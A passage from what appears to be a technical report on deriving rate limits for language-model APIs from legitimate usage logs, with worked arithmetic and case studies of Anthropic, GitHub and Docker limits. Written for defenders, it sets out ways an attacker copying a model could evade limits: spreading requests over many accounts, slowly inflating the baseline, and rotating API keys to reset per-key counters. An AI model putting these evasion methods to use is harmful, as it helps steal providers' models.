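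The 43 developers came to the study through the researchers' own day-to-day work on software systems, so they may use agents more heavily than most programmers. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SMetric*, recorded two hours of traffic in a much larger commercial setting, a paid coding product served by two Alibaba clusters with at least thousands of accelerator chips each. There too, on 29 May 2026, agents sent most of the requests without anyone typing. Even within this single product, the top quarter of sessions used more than 80% of the tokens.

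Much automated traffic involves no agent. One of the two Alibaba traces in *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (2025) consists of requests from business customers' programs, for example to translate documents or classify requests from their own users. A firm with a backlog of documents may send thousands of requests overnight and then almost none for a week.

Speed and the lack of human pauses therefore don't distinguish an attacker from an honest program. Someone who collects 1,000 answers a day to copy a model sends about as many requests as one developer with a busy agent. But their requests may look quite different. A typical call in the developers' logs reused about 119,000 tokens of earlier conversation, added 875 new ones and returned 214. An attacker who sends thousands of short, unrelated questions would not produce that pattern, although one who imitates an agent would.

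### Who is behind an identifier

All these counts treat each identifier as one customer. Chutes' *Network Stats* warns that its user count leaves out people who arrive through third-party services such as OpenRouter, which forwards its customers' requests to many models. Nixon and colleagues suspect that some of the heaviest users are proxies, routers or automated applications. An account that sends 410,049 requests an hour could serve thousands of people.

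A relay that resells access without permission would look much the same, with one identifier sending a very high volume and a wide range of requests. An operator can distinguish the two through contracts, payment records or a conversation with the customer, but not from request counts. The distinction matters most for the few accounts with the highest usage, because the legitimate ones among them determine how high a limit must be to avoid blocking any legitimate customer.

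Sometimes one party holds several accounts instead. In one hour of the Chutes trace, Khilar found 46 accounts that each completed between 183 and 191 requests, almost all to the same model. In another hour, 56 accounts completed 167 to 175 each. Independent customers would not match so closely, and the timing suggested that a single program was sending requests through the accounts in turn. Khilar does not know who ran them, and notes that sharing accounts this way may be legitimate on an open platform.

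Either way, these groups distort a baseline. The 46 accounts together sent about 8,600 requests in the hour, but each one looks like a fairly heavy ordinary customer. Counting by account therefore adds 46 customers to the upper part of the distribution and raises any limit set from it. If the accounts belonged to an attacker, the attacker would have helped to raise the limit. Nixon and colleagues also saw many users of one model become active in the same part of a month, and suggest that people may have spread their traffic over several accounts to stay under the platform's limits.

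Abuse by a single account can be just as hard to see. In the running example, an account carrying out the attack over 30 days would send 3,333 requests a day. That is about three times the average for small clients in the Alibaba sample, but less than 1/200 of the average for the 29 large ones. Nobody has labeled the requests in these records as honest or dishonest, so a provider that uses the data unfiltered counts any past abuse as normal use.

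Existing limits make logs of completed requests understate demand. A customer who wanted to send 5,000 requests a day but could send only 1,000 appears in the log as someone who needs 1,000. A new limit based on that log would keep the old restriction, even if the old number was a guess.

Platforms attract different customers. When Zhang and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 marketplace requests by subject, nearly half were about science, and programming was one of the smaller categories. On Chutes, customers used one of the most popular models heavily for coding and another mainly for chat and role-play. Traffic on Chutes was highest on weekday afternoons and evenings (UTC), while marketplace traffic had no strong daily cycle.

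Several of the most popular models on Chutes had published weights that anyone could download, so there was less reason to copy them through an API. A company that keeps its model's weights secret is likely to attract more people who want to copy it, and perhaps a different mix of honest customers. Neither of the two large records with identifiers comes from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Those providers can expect a similar skew in their own traffic, but they would need their own logs to get the numbers for a limit.

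## Deriving a limit from legitimate traffic, step by step

A provider can turn its own logs into a usage-derived limit in ten steps:

1. Choose the principal to count and the unit to count in.
2. Collect a baseline and remove known abuse from it.
3. Choose the windows, usually a minute, a day and a month.
4. For each window, find each principal's peak, such as the number of requests on their busiest day.
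5. Choose a tolerated false-block rate, the share of legitimate principals that the limit may stop in, say, a month.
6. Sort the peaks and read off the matching percentile. For a false-block rate of 1%, this is the 99th percentile, the value that 99% of the peaks stay below.
7. Add a margin.
8. Run the limit in report-only mode, in which the server records whom it would have refused but still answers them.
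9. Enforce the limit.
10. Recompute it as usage changes.

The service with 2,000 customers and a capacity limit of 100 requests a second shows how much these choices matter.

### Preparing the baseline

The principal should be something a customer cannot easily replace. Most customers can create a new API key in seconds, so an account or organisation is a better principal than a key. For a language model, the best unit is output tokens, but the example counts requests to keep the arithmetic short.

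The baseline has to cover at least the period over which the false-block rate is measured, so a provider that wants to know how many customers a limit would stop in a month needs at least a month of logs. A longer record will also include firms that run one large job a quarter. The logs should include refused requests, because an existing limit hides demand above it. GitHub's *Best practices for configuring API rate limits* recommends logging fields such as the user, the part of the API they called and the status code. Refusals show which customers wanted more than the old limit allowed, but not how much more, since many programs retry automatically and one unmet request can appear ten times.

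The provider then removes the abuse it knows about from the traffic, such as requests from accounts it closed for copying a model or requests made with stolen keys. If a single program controls several accounts, the provider should count them as one principal.

Deleting the heaviest accounts is an unsafe way to clean a baseline. Wang and colleagues point out that heavy legitimate use and distributed extraction can produce overlapping query volumes. A provider that deleted accounts by volume would remove its honest heavy customers from the baseline, and the new limit would block them.

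Each window needs its own peaks, since one customer may have a very busy minute in an otherwise quiet month.

### From daily requests to a limit

Suppose the daily request counts of the 2,000 customers follow a log-normal distribution, meaning the logarithms of the counts form a bell curve. The median is 40 requests a day, and the standard deviation of the logarithms, sigma, is 1.5. About two thirds of customers send between 9 and 179 requests a day. The average is 123, about three times the median, because a few customers send far more than the rest.

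The number of requests that lies z standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve is

L = 40 · e^(1.5·z)

For the 99th percentile, z is 2.326 and L is about 1,310. On any one day, 1% of customers, or 20 of them, send more than this.

It would be a mistake to conclude that a cap of 1,310 a day has a false-block rate of 1%. That is the rate for a single day, and in a month each customer has 30 chances to go over. If p is the chance of crossing the limit on one day, and the days are independent of each other, the share of customers who cross it at least once in n days is

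f = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.01 and n = 30, this comes to 26%. The cap would stop 520 of the 2,000 customers at some point in the month.

To stop only 1% of customers in a month, the provider solves the formula for p, which gives 1 − 0.99^(1/30), or 0.0335%, about one customer-day in 3,000. The matching z is about 3.40, so the limit is 40 · e^5.1, or about 6,560 requests a day.

This limit of 6,560 requests a day is 164 times what the median customer sends and about 1/1,300 of the 8.64 million that the capacity limit allows. An attacker with one account who wants 100,000 answers now needs about 15 days (100,000 / 6,560), up from 17 minutes under the capacity limit. With ten accounts, the attack takes a day and a half.

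The tolerated false-block rate has a large effect on this delay. If the provider accepted 5% a month, the limit would be about 3,230 requests a day and the attack would last 31 days. At 0.1%, the limit would be about 15,800 and the attack would last six days. The rate also determines how many complaints staff must handle. At 1%, about 20 customers a month hit the limit, so one person can look into each case, which would be impossible with 520.

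### Heavy users tend to stay heavy

The figure of 6,560 assumes that a customer who was busy today is no more likely than anyone else to be busy tomorrow. In practice, some customers are regularly busier than others. For example, a translation firm sends many requests on most working days, while a student might try the API only once.

Traffic records support this, with exceptions. Nixon and colleagues plotted a month of requests to two popular models on Chutes. Many users of one model stayed active for days or weeks, and several sent requests at regular intervals. On the other model, many users became active in the same part of the month. Xiang and colleagues found that most clients of Alibaba's service behaved stably and a few of the largest caused most of the swings in traffic.

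*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) studies a tool that searches and summarises patient records. It defines "power users" as the fifth of users with the most tasks per active day (527 people). They were active on a median of 7 days, compared with 3 for other users. But 64 of them (12%) were active on only one day, partly because one busy day is enough to qualify. A provider that looked only at busy days would therefore group lasting heavy users with people who had a single burst of activity.

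To see how much persistence matters, suppose each customer's daily requests vary around that customer's usual level. The overall distribution of daily requests stays the same, with a median of 40 and a sigma of 1.5, while the share of the variance in log daily requests that comes from lasting differences between customers changes. The table gives approximate results for a 30-day month.

| Variance from lasting differences | Customers who cross 1,310 at least once | Daily limit that stops 1% of customers | Time to collect 100,000 answers |
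|---|---|---|---|
| None (independent days) | 26% | 6,560 | 15 days |
| Half | 13% | 5,700 | 18 days |
| 80% | 6% | 4,000 | 25 days |
| All | 1% | 1,310 | 76 days |

The more heavy use persists from day to day, the lower the limit can be. Assuming independent days gives the highest limit in the table, which is an upper bound as long as a busy day does not make the following days quieter. But persistence also makes blocks worse for the customers affected. If all the variance came from lasting differences between customers, a cap of 1,310 would stop the same 20 customers every day. Waiting until the next day would not help them, so they would need a higher limit.

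The provider can set the limit without knowing which row describes its customers. It can take each customer's busiest day in the month and sort these 2,000 peaks. A false-block rate of 1% allows 20 customers above the limit, so the limit goes between the 20th and 21st highest peaks. The observed peaks already reflect any persistence in the traffic, so the method does not assume that days are independent or that usage is log-normal.

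Microsoft's advice for Azure Front Door, which filters traffic to websites, uses the same idea with shorter windows. In *Monitoring web application traffic for configuring rate limit on Azure Front Door*, andrewmathu (2025) recommends finding each client's highest request count in any five minutes and setting the limit near the 95th percentile of those peaks. In a week of demonstration traffic, the busiest client peaked at 459 requests, the next at 106, and most stayed well below 30. Only the busiest client would have exceeded the suggested limit of 120 to 150, so the author seems to have relied more on judgment than on the percentile here. The service also counts requests by network address, so many people sharing an office connection can be counted as one client.

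A monthly cap can restrain an attacker more than a daily one, because an honest customer's busiest day is usually well above their average. In the 80% row, the 99th percentile of monthly totals is about 34,000 requests, while an account that used its full daily allowance of 4,000 would reach 120,000 in a month. Under both caps, an attacker who started on the first of the month and wanted 100,000 answers would get 34,000 in each of the first two months and the remaining 32,000 early in the third, taking about 68 days instead of 25. If each cap wrongly blocks 1% of honest customers, the two together could block up to 2%.

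### Sampling error and the margin

The 99th percentile of 2,000 customers depends on the 20 above it, so it would vary if the provider drew another 2,000 from the same population. For the daily figure of 1,310, about 95% of such samples would give a value between 1,050 and 1,700. With only 200 customers, the percentile would depend on two of them, and gaining or losing one large customer could change it greatly. A small provider may do better to use a lower percentile with a larger margin, or to set individual limits for its largest customers.

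The margin covers this sampling error and growth in usage between calculations. If peaks in the example gave a limit of 4,000 and the provider enforced 6,560, the margin would be 64%, which is generous. An attacker can use the margin too, so a provider worried about copying could choose 5,000 instead, and the attack would last 20 days.

Undetected abuse also distorts the percentile. Suppose an attacker has ten accounts among the customers, each sending more than any honest customer. They make up about half of the accounts above the 99th percentile, so the limit rises to the level that only about ten honest customers exceed. In the example, this raises the daily figure from 1,310 to about 1,900. With 21 or more such accounts, the attacker controls every account above the percentile and can choose the limit.

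### Two published procedures

Cloudflare's *Volumetric Abuse Detection* describes a service that recommends a per-session limit to API owners for each operation, such as logging in or resetting a password. The owner tells Cloudflare how to recognise a session, for instance by the authorisation token in a request header. The service then groups each session's requests from the past seven days into 10-minute periods and uses them to calculate the limit.

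It also shows the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles. In Cloudflare's example, a 90th percentile of 83 means that 90% of sessions never reached 83 requests in any 10 minutes. These are percentiles of peaks, as in step 6. Cloudflare advises customers to use its overall recommendation instead, because a limit set at a single percentile may block too many honest users when there are many outliers. It does not publish the formula for that recommendation.

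Cloudflare used to require at least 50 distinct sessions to reach an operation within a 24-hour period before it would recommend a limit. Its current documentation lists only "sufficient eligible traffic" as the requirement. Fifty sessions are a small sample for setting a limit, since only five lie above the 90th percentile and the 99th depends on the busiest session. Each recommendation therefore comes with a confidence level, which the earlier documentation described as generally lower for operations with few sessions and highly variable use. If confidence is low, Cloudflare advises running the rule in log mode to check whether it would have stopped honest users before switching to blocking.

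The 10-minute period suits the "blatant volumetric abuse" that the service is meant to stop, but a patient attacker could still get around it. A session that sent 83 requests every 10 minutes would make 11,952 a day and collect 100,000 answers in a little over eight days. A model provider would also need a daily or monthly cap.

Cloudflare's *Find appropriate rate limit* describes a manual method in which a website owner views the request rates of the 50 busiest clients in a quiet period and moves a line up or down to choose a limit. The owner then checks the limit against a period that included a known attack. A good limit would have blocked the attack and let ordinary traffic through. This works well for floods, but a model provider may have no record of a past extraction attack to test against.

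GitHub has published a procedure for setting rate limits on GitHub Enterprise Server, the version of its system that firms run on their own machines. It has four phases: observe, baseline, refine and maintain. The administrator first studies the logs to find the heaviest users, the busiest parts of the API and wasteful habits, such as programs that repeatedly check for changes. They then set a high initial limit, for example 25,000 requests an hour, and the server starts logging how much of the allowance each user has left. The administrator contacts teams that come close to the limit and helps them combine or store requests, then lowers the limit gradually, checking for disruption after each change.

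This procedure is partly meant to manage server capacity. GitHub says that the final limit should match both the server's capacity and actual usage, and its main worry is one program slowing the system for everyone. Starting with a high limit does little harm when the danger is overload, because the administrator can lower it as soon as the server slows down. A model provider faces a different risk, because an attacker sending 25,000 requests an hour can collect 100,000 answers in four hours, long before the first review.

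Report-only mode carries the same risk, and it has to run for a month to measure a monthly false-block rate. The provider can reduce the risk by enforcing a loose temporary cap while it tests the real one. If that cap were 65,600 requests in any 24 hours, ten times the planned limit, very few honest customers would reach it, and the attack would take more than a day.

At the end of the test month, the provider compares the number of customers the limit would have stopped with the number it expected. With a 1% rate and 2,000 customers, it expects 20, though chance could give from about 11 to 29. If the count is 60, the baseline probably missed part of the customers' normal work, and the provider should look at who the 60 are before it enforces the limit.

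### Different limits for different customers

One limit for everybody has to accommodate the largest honest customers. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 customers were firms that process documents in bulk and each send 50,000 requests a day. They make up 2% of customers, so the 99th percentile falls among them, and the common limit rises to at least 50,000 requests a day. An attacker could then collect 100,000 answers in two days. If the provider gave these firms their own limits, it could keep a much lower one for the other 1,960.

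Such a separation matters more in real traffic than in the example. The top 1.2% of customers send about 22% of all requests in the invented population, but the top 1.2% of clients sent 90% in the sample that Xiang and colleagues studied.

A provider can sort customers by plan, contract or stated use. Cloudflare gives the example of limiting free-tier users to five requests a minute and premium-tier users to 50. Sorting by volume alone would let an attacker move into the bulk group just by sending more requests. Forty firms are too few for a reliable percentile, so the provider would have to agree a limit with each of them.

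New accounts have no history, so the provider can give them a low starting allowance that grows as they build up a record. Suppose a new account may send 100 requests a day in its first week, and the allowance doubles every week until it reaches 6,560. The table shows how long it takes to collect 100,000 answers if the attacker uses every account's full allowance.

| New accounts | 6,560 a day from the start | 100 a day, doubling weekly |
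|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 days | 51 days |
| 10 | 1.5 days | 27 days |
| 100 | less than a day | 8.5 days |

The starting allowance slows attackers with many new accounts the most. Under the ordinary limit, a hundred accounts can finish on the first day, because each needs only 1,000 answers. Under the growing allowance they need more than a week, and in that time the provider may notice that a hundred new customers are all using their full allowance. An attacker can avoid the delay by opening accounts early and leaving them idle, unless the allowance grows only with use.

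The allowance would also restrict honest new customers. In the example, 27% of customers send more than 100 requests on a given day, so the allowance would restrict about the same share of new customers if they behave like established ones. A firm launching a product, for example, can't wait seven weeks for a higher limit.

OpenAI lets customers shorten the wait by paying. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists a Free tier and Tiers 1 to 5, which customers reach after paying $5, $50, $100, $250 and $1,000. At Tier 5, an organisation can use up to $200,000 worth of service a month. Requiring payment discourages people who open accounts for fun, but it gives little evidence of honest purpose. Someone copying a valuable model would spend the first $1,000 anyway, and that spending opens the highest tier.

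Once an account has a history, the provider can base its limit on its own past usage. This personal baseline might set the limit at three times the account's busiest day in the previous month, with a minimum of 100 requests a day and a maximum of 6,560. A customer whose busiest day was 200 requests would then have a limit of 600. If a thief stole this customer's key at the start of a month and the provider recomputed limits monthly, the thief's own requests would raise the limit to 1,800 in the second month and 5,400 in the third. Collecting 100,000 answers would take about 65 days, compared with 15 at the maximum limit, and the customer would probably notice the bill before then. If the provider recomputed limits daily, it would take only about 17 days.

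An attacker who opened the account can raise its limit in the same way, and there is no honest owner to notice the bill. If the attacker uses the full allowance in each period, the limit rises from 100 to 300, 900 and 2,700, then reaches the maximum in the fifth period, which is the fifth day if the provider recomputes the limit daily and the fifth month if it does so monthly.

Personal baselines also block honest customers whose business suddenly grows. *Announcing API Abuse Detection*, in which Solomon and Vissers introduced Cloudflare's method, describes a sports website whose visitors check scores far more often during the basketball finals. The method raises the limit when traffic rises for everyone and acts only when one individual stands out. A model provider could also raise all personal limits when many customers grow at once. A single customer whose product becomes popular overnight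 would still need help from a person.

That help consists of exceptions on request. GitHub's *Configuring rate limits* tells administrators to keep users informed while adjusting limits, and says they can exempt specific people. GitHub says its separate limit on GraphQL, a language for querying its data, still applies to exempt users. A model provider could likewise raise a firm's daily cap but keep a monthly one, because an account with no limit would be the most valuable one to steal.

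A customer who asks for an exception has to tell the provider who they are and what they need the answers for. An attacker can lie, but has to do so for every account, and each lie leaves a record that staff can compare with the account's later queries. For this to work for honest customers, the provider has to reply quickly and warn them before they reach the limit.

### When an attacker raises the baseline slowly

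Recomputing a limit keeps it matched to legitimate use, but also lets an attacker influence it. A sudden jump in traffic attracts attention, but if the attacker's accounts increase their requests by a few percent a week, each new baseline includes the previous increase, and the limit rises too.

Researchers studied this problem in network security well before language models. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested three ways of feeding misleading traffic to a detector while it learned a large network's normal traffic pattern. The detector flags departures from that pattern, and each method substantially improved an attacker's chance of getting past it.

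The attacker's share of the traffic makes a large difference. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) analyses a detector that keeps a running average of normal traffic and flags anything too far from it. The paper proves that an attacker with a given share of the traffic can move the average only a limited distance. In its tests on web requests, an attacker needed 5% to 20% of the traffic to succeed. A 99th percentile is easier to move than this kind of average, because just over 1% of the accounts can determine it if they all send more than the honest ones.

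A provider can make its limit harder for an attacker to raise by tying it to the median. The 6,560 in the example is 164 times the median of 40, and the provider could keep this multiple fixed and recompute only the median. If an attacker then added 200 very busy accounts to the 2,000 honest ones, the median would rise from 40 to about 48 and the limit to about 7,900. The same 200 accounts would completely determine the 99th percentile. But a fixed multiple misses real changes among the heaviest customers, for example when more of them start using coding agents.

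Restricting how much each recalculation can change the limit helps only for a while. If the limit can rise by at most 10% a month, it can still go from 6,560 to about 20,600 in a year. Anyone who compares each month only with the previous one will see nothing unusual.

Comparing the current baseline with a frozen copy of an old one shows the total change. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, found that a slow ramp sharply weakened every detector studied, and recommends keeping frozen copies of the reference data beside the rolling ones and checking how far the thresholds drift. Khilar's detectors look for groups of accounts that ask unusual questions, not for high volume, but a rate limit that a provider recomputes from recent traffic has the same weakness. If the limit from this month's baseline is twice the one from a copy made a year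 ago, staff can check which accounts caused the increase and exclude suspicious ones from the baseline.

The comparison doesn't show whether the growth was legitimate. On Chutes, users changed which models they used and repeat requests came faster within a year, so an old baseline would also flag ordinary customers. The provider therefore has to replace the frozen baseline from time to time, and the new one will include traffic from any patient attacker whose accounts it has not yet identified.

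## Services that set limits from usage, and whom the limits stopped

Anthropic, GitHub and Docker have each explained a limit by describing how customers behaved, and have said how few of them it would stop. Most of these limits apply to subscriptions with a fixed monthly price, not to APIs billed by the token. A subscriber who uses more costs the company more to serve but, unlike an API customer, doesn't pay more. The company therefore has a financial reason to cap subscribers even when nobody is copying its model.

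### Anthropic's weekly limits

Anthropic sells subscriptions to Claude at $20 a month (Pro) and $100 or $200 a month (Max). They include its coding agent, Claude Code, and originally had a usage limit that reset every five hours. On 28 July 2025 the company announced additional weekly limits, which it estimated would apply to less than 5% of subscribers based on usage at the time (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some customers were running Claude Code day and night, and one on a $200 plan had used "tens of thousands" of dollars' worth of the model.

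The limits took effect on 28 August. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August*, one cap covered all models and a second covered Claude Opus 4 alone. Anthropic expected subscribers to get 40 to 80 hours a week with Claude Sonnet 4, depending on project size and settings. The wide range suggests that the limit is based on computation rather than time.

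In Zhu and colleagues' logs, coding agents made about one call every 29 seconds, so 40 to 80 hours would allow roughly 5,000 to 10,000 calls. At that rate, the attacker in the running example would need 10 to 20 weeks to collect 100,000 answers through one subscription. The attacker would probably need less time, because a short question uses far less computation than an agent's call, which includes a long conversation.

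Anthropic's e-mail to subscribers, which a user posted online as *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, gave two reasons for the limits. Some customers broke the rules by sharing accounts or reselling access, and others ran Claude around the clock. The second group had done nothing wrong, and Anthropic called their work "remarkable" and said it wanted to make it possible. The 5% includes both groups, but the company did not say how many people were in each. VentureBeat reported that developers complained the change punished many people for what a few had done.

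### Subscriptions and automated agents

In March 2026 Anthropic tightened the five-hour limit during its busiest hours, 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer, announced the change on X, according to TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours*. He expected about 7% of users to reach limits they would not have reached before. PiunikaWeb (2026) adds that Pro subscribers were the most affected, and that the figure for the $200 plan was only about 2%.

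The stated reason was growing demand, so this was a capacity limit, although the company used customer records to predict its effect. It would hardly slow someone copying a model, because the weekly limits stayed the same and a program can collect answers at night.

Honest subscribers had trouble working out what had happened. Some reasonably suspected a bug, since Anthropic had reset everyone's Claude Code limits less than a month earlier after a fault used up allowances too quickly (MacRumors, *Claude Code Users Report Rapid Rate Limit Drain, Suspect Bug*, 2026). After looking into the complaints, Anthropic mainly blamed the peak-hour limits and very long conversations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude Code's usage drain comes down to peak-hour caps*. Claude could by then handle conversations of up to a million tokens, and a longer conversation uses up the allowance faster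 even if the customer types no more than before.

In early April, Anthropic's subscriptions stopped covering OpenClaw, an open-source agent that many people ran on their Claude plans. Users who wanted to keep it had to pay for the extra usage. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, as saying that the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools".

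Anthropic did not publish the share of subscribers who lost this use. The Next Web (2026) reported that thousands of users faced costs up to 50 times higher. The 50-fold figure is the top of a range, so it is a poor guide to the increase for a typical OpenClaw user.

In May the company proposed a compromise under which, from 15 June, agent tools would draw on a separate monthly credit of $20, $100 or $200, depending on the plan, and be billed at the ordinary API price once that ran out. Zed, which makes a code editor that can run Claude Code, told its users that this would be a major cost increase for heavy users of agents. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports that subscribers replied angrily on X and that OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of Codex, its own coding agent.

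Anthropic paused the plan on 15 June. Its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* said that agent use, including use through outside apps, still counted towards the ordinary subscription limits. By October Anthropic had added API credits to its more expensive plans, but a customer signed in with a subscription still used the same allowance for agents as for everything else.

Anthropic also raised limits as it obtained more computers. On 6 May, after a deal to use a SpaceX data centre, it doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits and ended the peak-hour reduction for Pro and Max (*Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*). It raised weekly limits by 50% from 13 May (*Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*), then set the permanent increase at 25% from 14 September. Reece (2026), a blogger who quoted the announcement, called the permanent increase "actually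 bad news" because it cut the current allowance by 17%.

These changes followed the supply of computers more than measured customer need. They also affect how much protection the limit gives. If an attacker uses the full weekly allowance, raising it by 50% shortens the attack by a third.

### Copilot's flat price and its meter

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had a similar problem with the unit it counted. Subscribers got a monthly allowance of "premium requests", and a quick question could use as many as an agent session lasting several hours. This system worked while most requests were small.

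GitHub's *Enforcing new limits and retiring Opus 4.6 Fast from Copilot Pro+* (10 April 2026) reported that more customers were running many tasks at once. GitHub acknowledged that "legitimate workflows" could explain this, but added limits because of the load on its servers. Ten days later it tightened the limits for individual plans, stopped accepting new subscribers and offered refunds. It said that a handful of requests now commonly cost more than the customer's monthly fee. It had also begun to cap each customer's weekly token use to control long sessions running in parallel.

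GitHub said it had set its weekly limits and its shorter session limits so that most users would not notice them, but gave no percentage. "Most" could mean anything from 51% to 99%, so in the running example of 2,000 customers, the limits could block anywhere from 980 people to 20. GitHub acknowledged that more customers were reaching the limits as agents did more of the work.

In late April GitHub (2026) announced that it would replace premium requests with metered billing on 1 June. Each plan would include credits, and each request would use them according to its tokens and the price of the model. GitHub said this would reduce "the need to gate heavy users", and promised looser limits once metering began. The first version gave Pro subscribers $10 of credits for their $10 fee. After complaints, GitHub added more usage to the existing plans and introduced a $100 plan for sustained heavy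 use. It began accepting new subscribers again in mid-June, according to its *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening* (2026).

After GitHub Copilot switched to metered billing, the problem for customers became the bill instead of the limit. Jacobs, in *GitHub just switched Copilot to metered billing*, collected reports from the first days. One customer used 5,000 credits, worth $50, on a couple of changes to a program, which was a quarter of the monthly allowance on the $100 plan. Another used 161 credits in a productive day by giving the model small, precise tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Github Copilot customers report up to 100-fold price hikes* has similar complaints. People with very high bills are more likely to post them, so these reports don't show how the typical customer fared.

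Metered billing solves GitHub's cost problem but does little to protect a model from copying. Jacobs gives Copilot prices of about $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5 and $1.25 for GPT-5.4 nano, a small model. At those prices, the output for 100,000 answers of 500 tokens each would cost $1,500 from GPT-5.5 and about $63 from GPT-5.4 nano. GitHub no longer loses money on a customer who buys that many answers, so it has less reason to stop the purchase. A provider that wants to prevent copying needs a volume limit even when customers cover the cost of every request.

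### Docker Hub's download limits

Docker Hub is an online library of container images, which are packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. In 2020 Docker analysed its download records and found that 1% of anonymous users, who had not logged in, made roughly 30% of all downloads. Docker said it based its new limits on this analysis so that they would not affect most users. From November, anonymous users could download 100 images in six hours from each network address. A free account could download 200 in the same period, and a paying customer 50,000 a day.

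A hundred downloads in six hours is one every 3.6 minutes, which Docker thought was ample for a developer at work. Docker expected the limits to affect 1.5% of the addresses that used the service on a given day, or about 40,000 out of more than 2 million. It said it set the limits because the heaviest users were expensive to serve and slowed the service for everyone else. These users weren't stealing, since the images were offered for download.

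Docker also changed what it counted. An image consists of layers, and the company had monitored downloads by layer because layers correspond most closely to the data it has to send. Users objected that they could not easily tell how many layers an image had, so Docker switched to counting requests for an image's manifest, the list of its contents. Users could follow this count more easily, but it matched Docker's costs less well. Checking for a new version of an image now used up part of the allowance even if there was nothing to download.

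Docker introduced the limits in steps. Its published schedule began at 500 downloads per six hours on 12 November, fell to 250 on the 16th and reached the final limits of 100 and 200 on the 18th. During the rollout it also enforced the full limits for short periods, partly to reach people without accounts, whom it could not e-mail. Through these trials Docker found firms that had not known they depended on Docker Hub, and paying customers whom it counted as anonymous because their programs had never logged in. Docker also worked with customers to find faults, such as a program that downloaded something every three seconds. At that rate, the program would make 7,200 downloads in six hours, 72 times the anonymous limit.

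A log of past traffic would have shown that these addresses were heavy users, but not that some belonged to paying customers. That is a reason to test a limit on live traffic before relying on it. A model API gives every caller a key, so its operator avoids this mistake, but can still take a customer whose program has a bug for an abuser.

Many open-source projects download images without logging in, and Red Hat's *Determine and Mitigate Impact of Docker Hub Pull Request Limits* warned that the limits' effect on these projects would be hard to assess. In *Feedback for the Docker team*, a user of four years called the limits reasonable and welcomed their gradual start, but had learned of them almost by chance.

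Docker's documentation, as archived in January 2026, still lists limits of 100 and 200 downloads per six hours, more than five years after they began, although paid plans no longer have a cap. Anthropic and GitHub had to revise their limits several times within months. The difference may be that developers kept downloading images at much the same pace, while coding agents multiplied the work one subscriber could request. The comparison is rough, because Docker may have accepted that its old limits now stop more people.

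### What the published percentages measure

Docker's 1.5% and Anthropic's 5% and 7% measure different things. Docker's figure is a share of network addresses on one day, and the share over a month would be larger unless the same addresses exceeded the limit every day. Anthropic's 5% is a share of subscribers over an unstated period. Its 7% includes only users who would newly reach a limit, so it excludes those the five-hour limit already stopped.

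All three are also forecasts that a company made from its own records and chose to publish. When a limit takes effect, some customers spread their work over the day, some buy a larger plan and others leave, so the number who reach the limit can be well above or below the forecast. Outsiders have no way to check that number. Exame's *Reset de uso do Claude* (2026) reports that when Anthropic found faults in November 2026 that had deducted too much usage, it offered a free reset to every subscriber on four paid plans but did not say how many accounts the faults had affected.

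No company here has published how much abuse its limit stopped. Anthropic named account sharing and resale as reasons for the 2025 limits, but it has not said whether either became less common afterwards. Outsiders can't judge a limit from the share of customers affected alone, because a cap that stops 5% of subscribers could be reasonable if most of them were reselling access but a poor choice if nearly all were programmers with a lot of work.

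### Keeping the heaviest customers

These limits often stopped the people the companies most wanted to keep. Anthropic described the May 2026 increases as a benefit for its "most dedicated customers", GitHub built a plan for heavy users, and OpenAI used free service to attract people Anthropic had annoyed. Heavy users are likely to depend on a product and to pay more for a larger allowance. But if the price doesn't rise with use, they can also be the least profitable customers, like the subscriber who used at least $20,000 worth of Claude on a $200 plan.

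This commercial pressure pushes limits upwards. Attackers benefit from any increase meant for honest heavy users unless the provider can tell the two apart, which it can rarely do from request counts alone. At the end of October 2026, Anthropic tried to separate them by verifying accounts. It renamed its $200 plan Ultra and removed the five-hour limit for verified accounts, as Infobae's *Anthropic cambia el nombre de sus planes Claude Max 5x y 20x* (2026) reports. Newer accounts keep the limit until they complete verification, which the company said was meant to prevent fraud and abuse. The weekly limit still applies to everyone, so verified customers can work longer without a break but cannot use more in a week.

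## Key rotation and the identity a limit is counted against

A Claude subscriber signs in to one account and has one weekly allowance, but an API customer may hold dozens of keys, create more in seconds and delete old ones. A limit of 6,560 requests a day therefore restricts the customer only if the server counts requests from all their keys together.

### Why customers must be able to replace their keys

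An API key works for anyone who has a copy, and copying it leaves no trace. Programmers sometimes publish code with a key still in it, and employees who know a key leave the firm. Many firms therefore practise *key rotation*, replacing every key after, say, 90 days, so that a copy nobody knows about stops working.

A leaked key has to be replaced quickly. GBHackers (2025) describes a test in which Entro Labs, the research arm of a security company, posted working Amazon keys on public sites such as GitHub and Pastebin. Attackers began probing them after 17 minutes on average, and after nine minutes in the fastest case. Entro sells protection against this kind of theft, so it has an interest in alarming results, but even if attackers took several hours, a provider would have no time to approve each new key by hand.

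Rotation also needs a period when both the old and new keys work. If a shop uses the same key in its website assistant and in the program that sorts its reviews, deleting that key first would stop both. The shop therefore creates the new key, updates the programs one at a time and deletes the old key last, which leaves it with two working keys for some hours or days. So a provider has to let customers create keys whenever they like and hold several at once.

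### A counter attached to the key

Suppose the provider in the running example counts daily requests separately for each key and allows ten keys per account. An account can then send 10 × 6,560 = 65,600 requests a day, and an attacker who wants 100,000 answers needs about a day and a half instead of 15 days.

An attacker can get past even the limit of 65,600 by replacing keys. At 100 requests a second, the most the servers allow, a key's allowance runs out in 66 seconds. A short program can then delete that key and create another, whose counter starts at zero. The account never has more than one key, so it never reaches the cap of ten. After 16 keys and 17 minutes the attacker has all 100,000 answers, as if the provider had set no daily limit.

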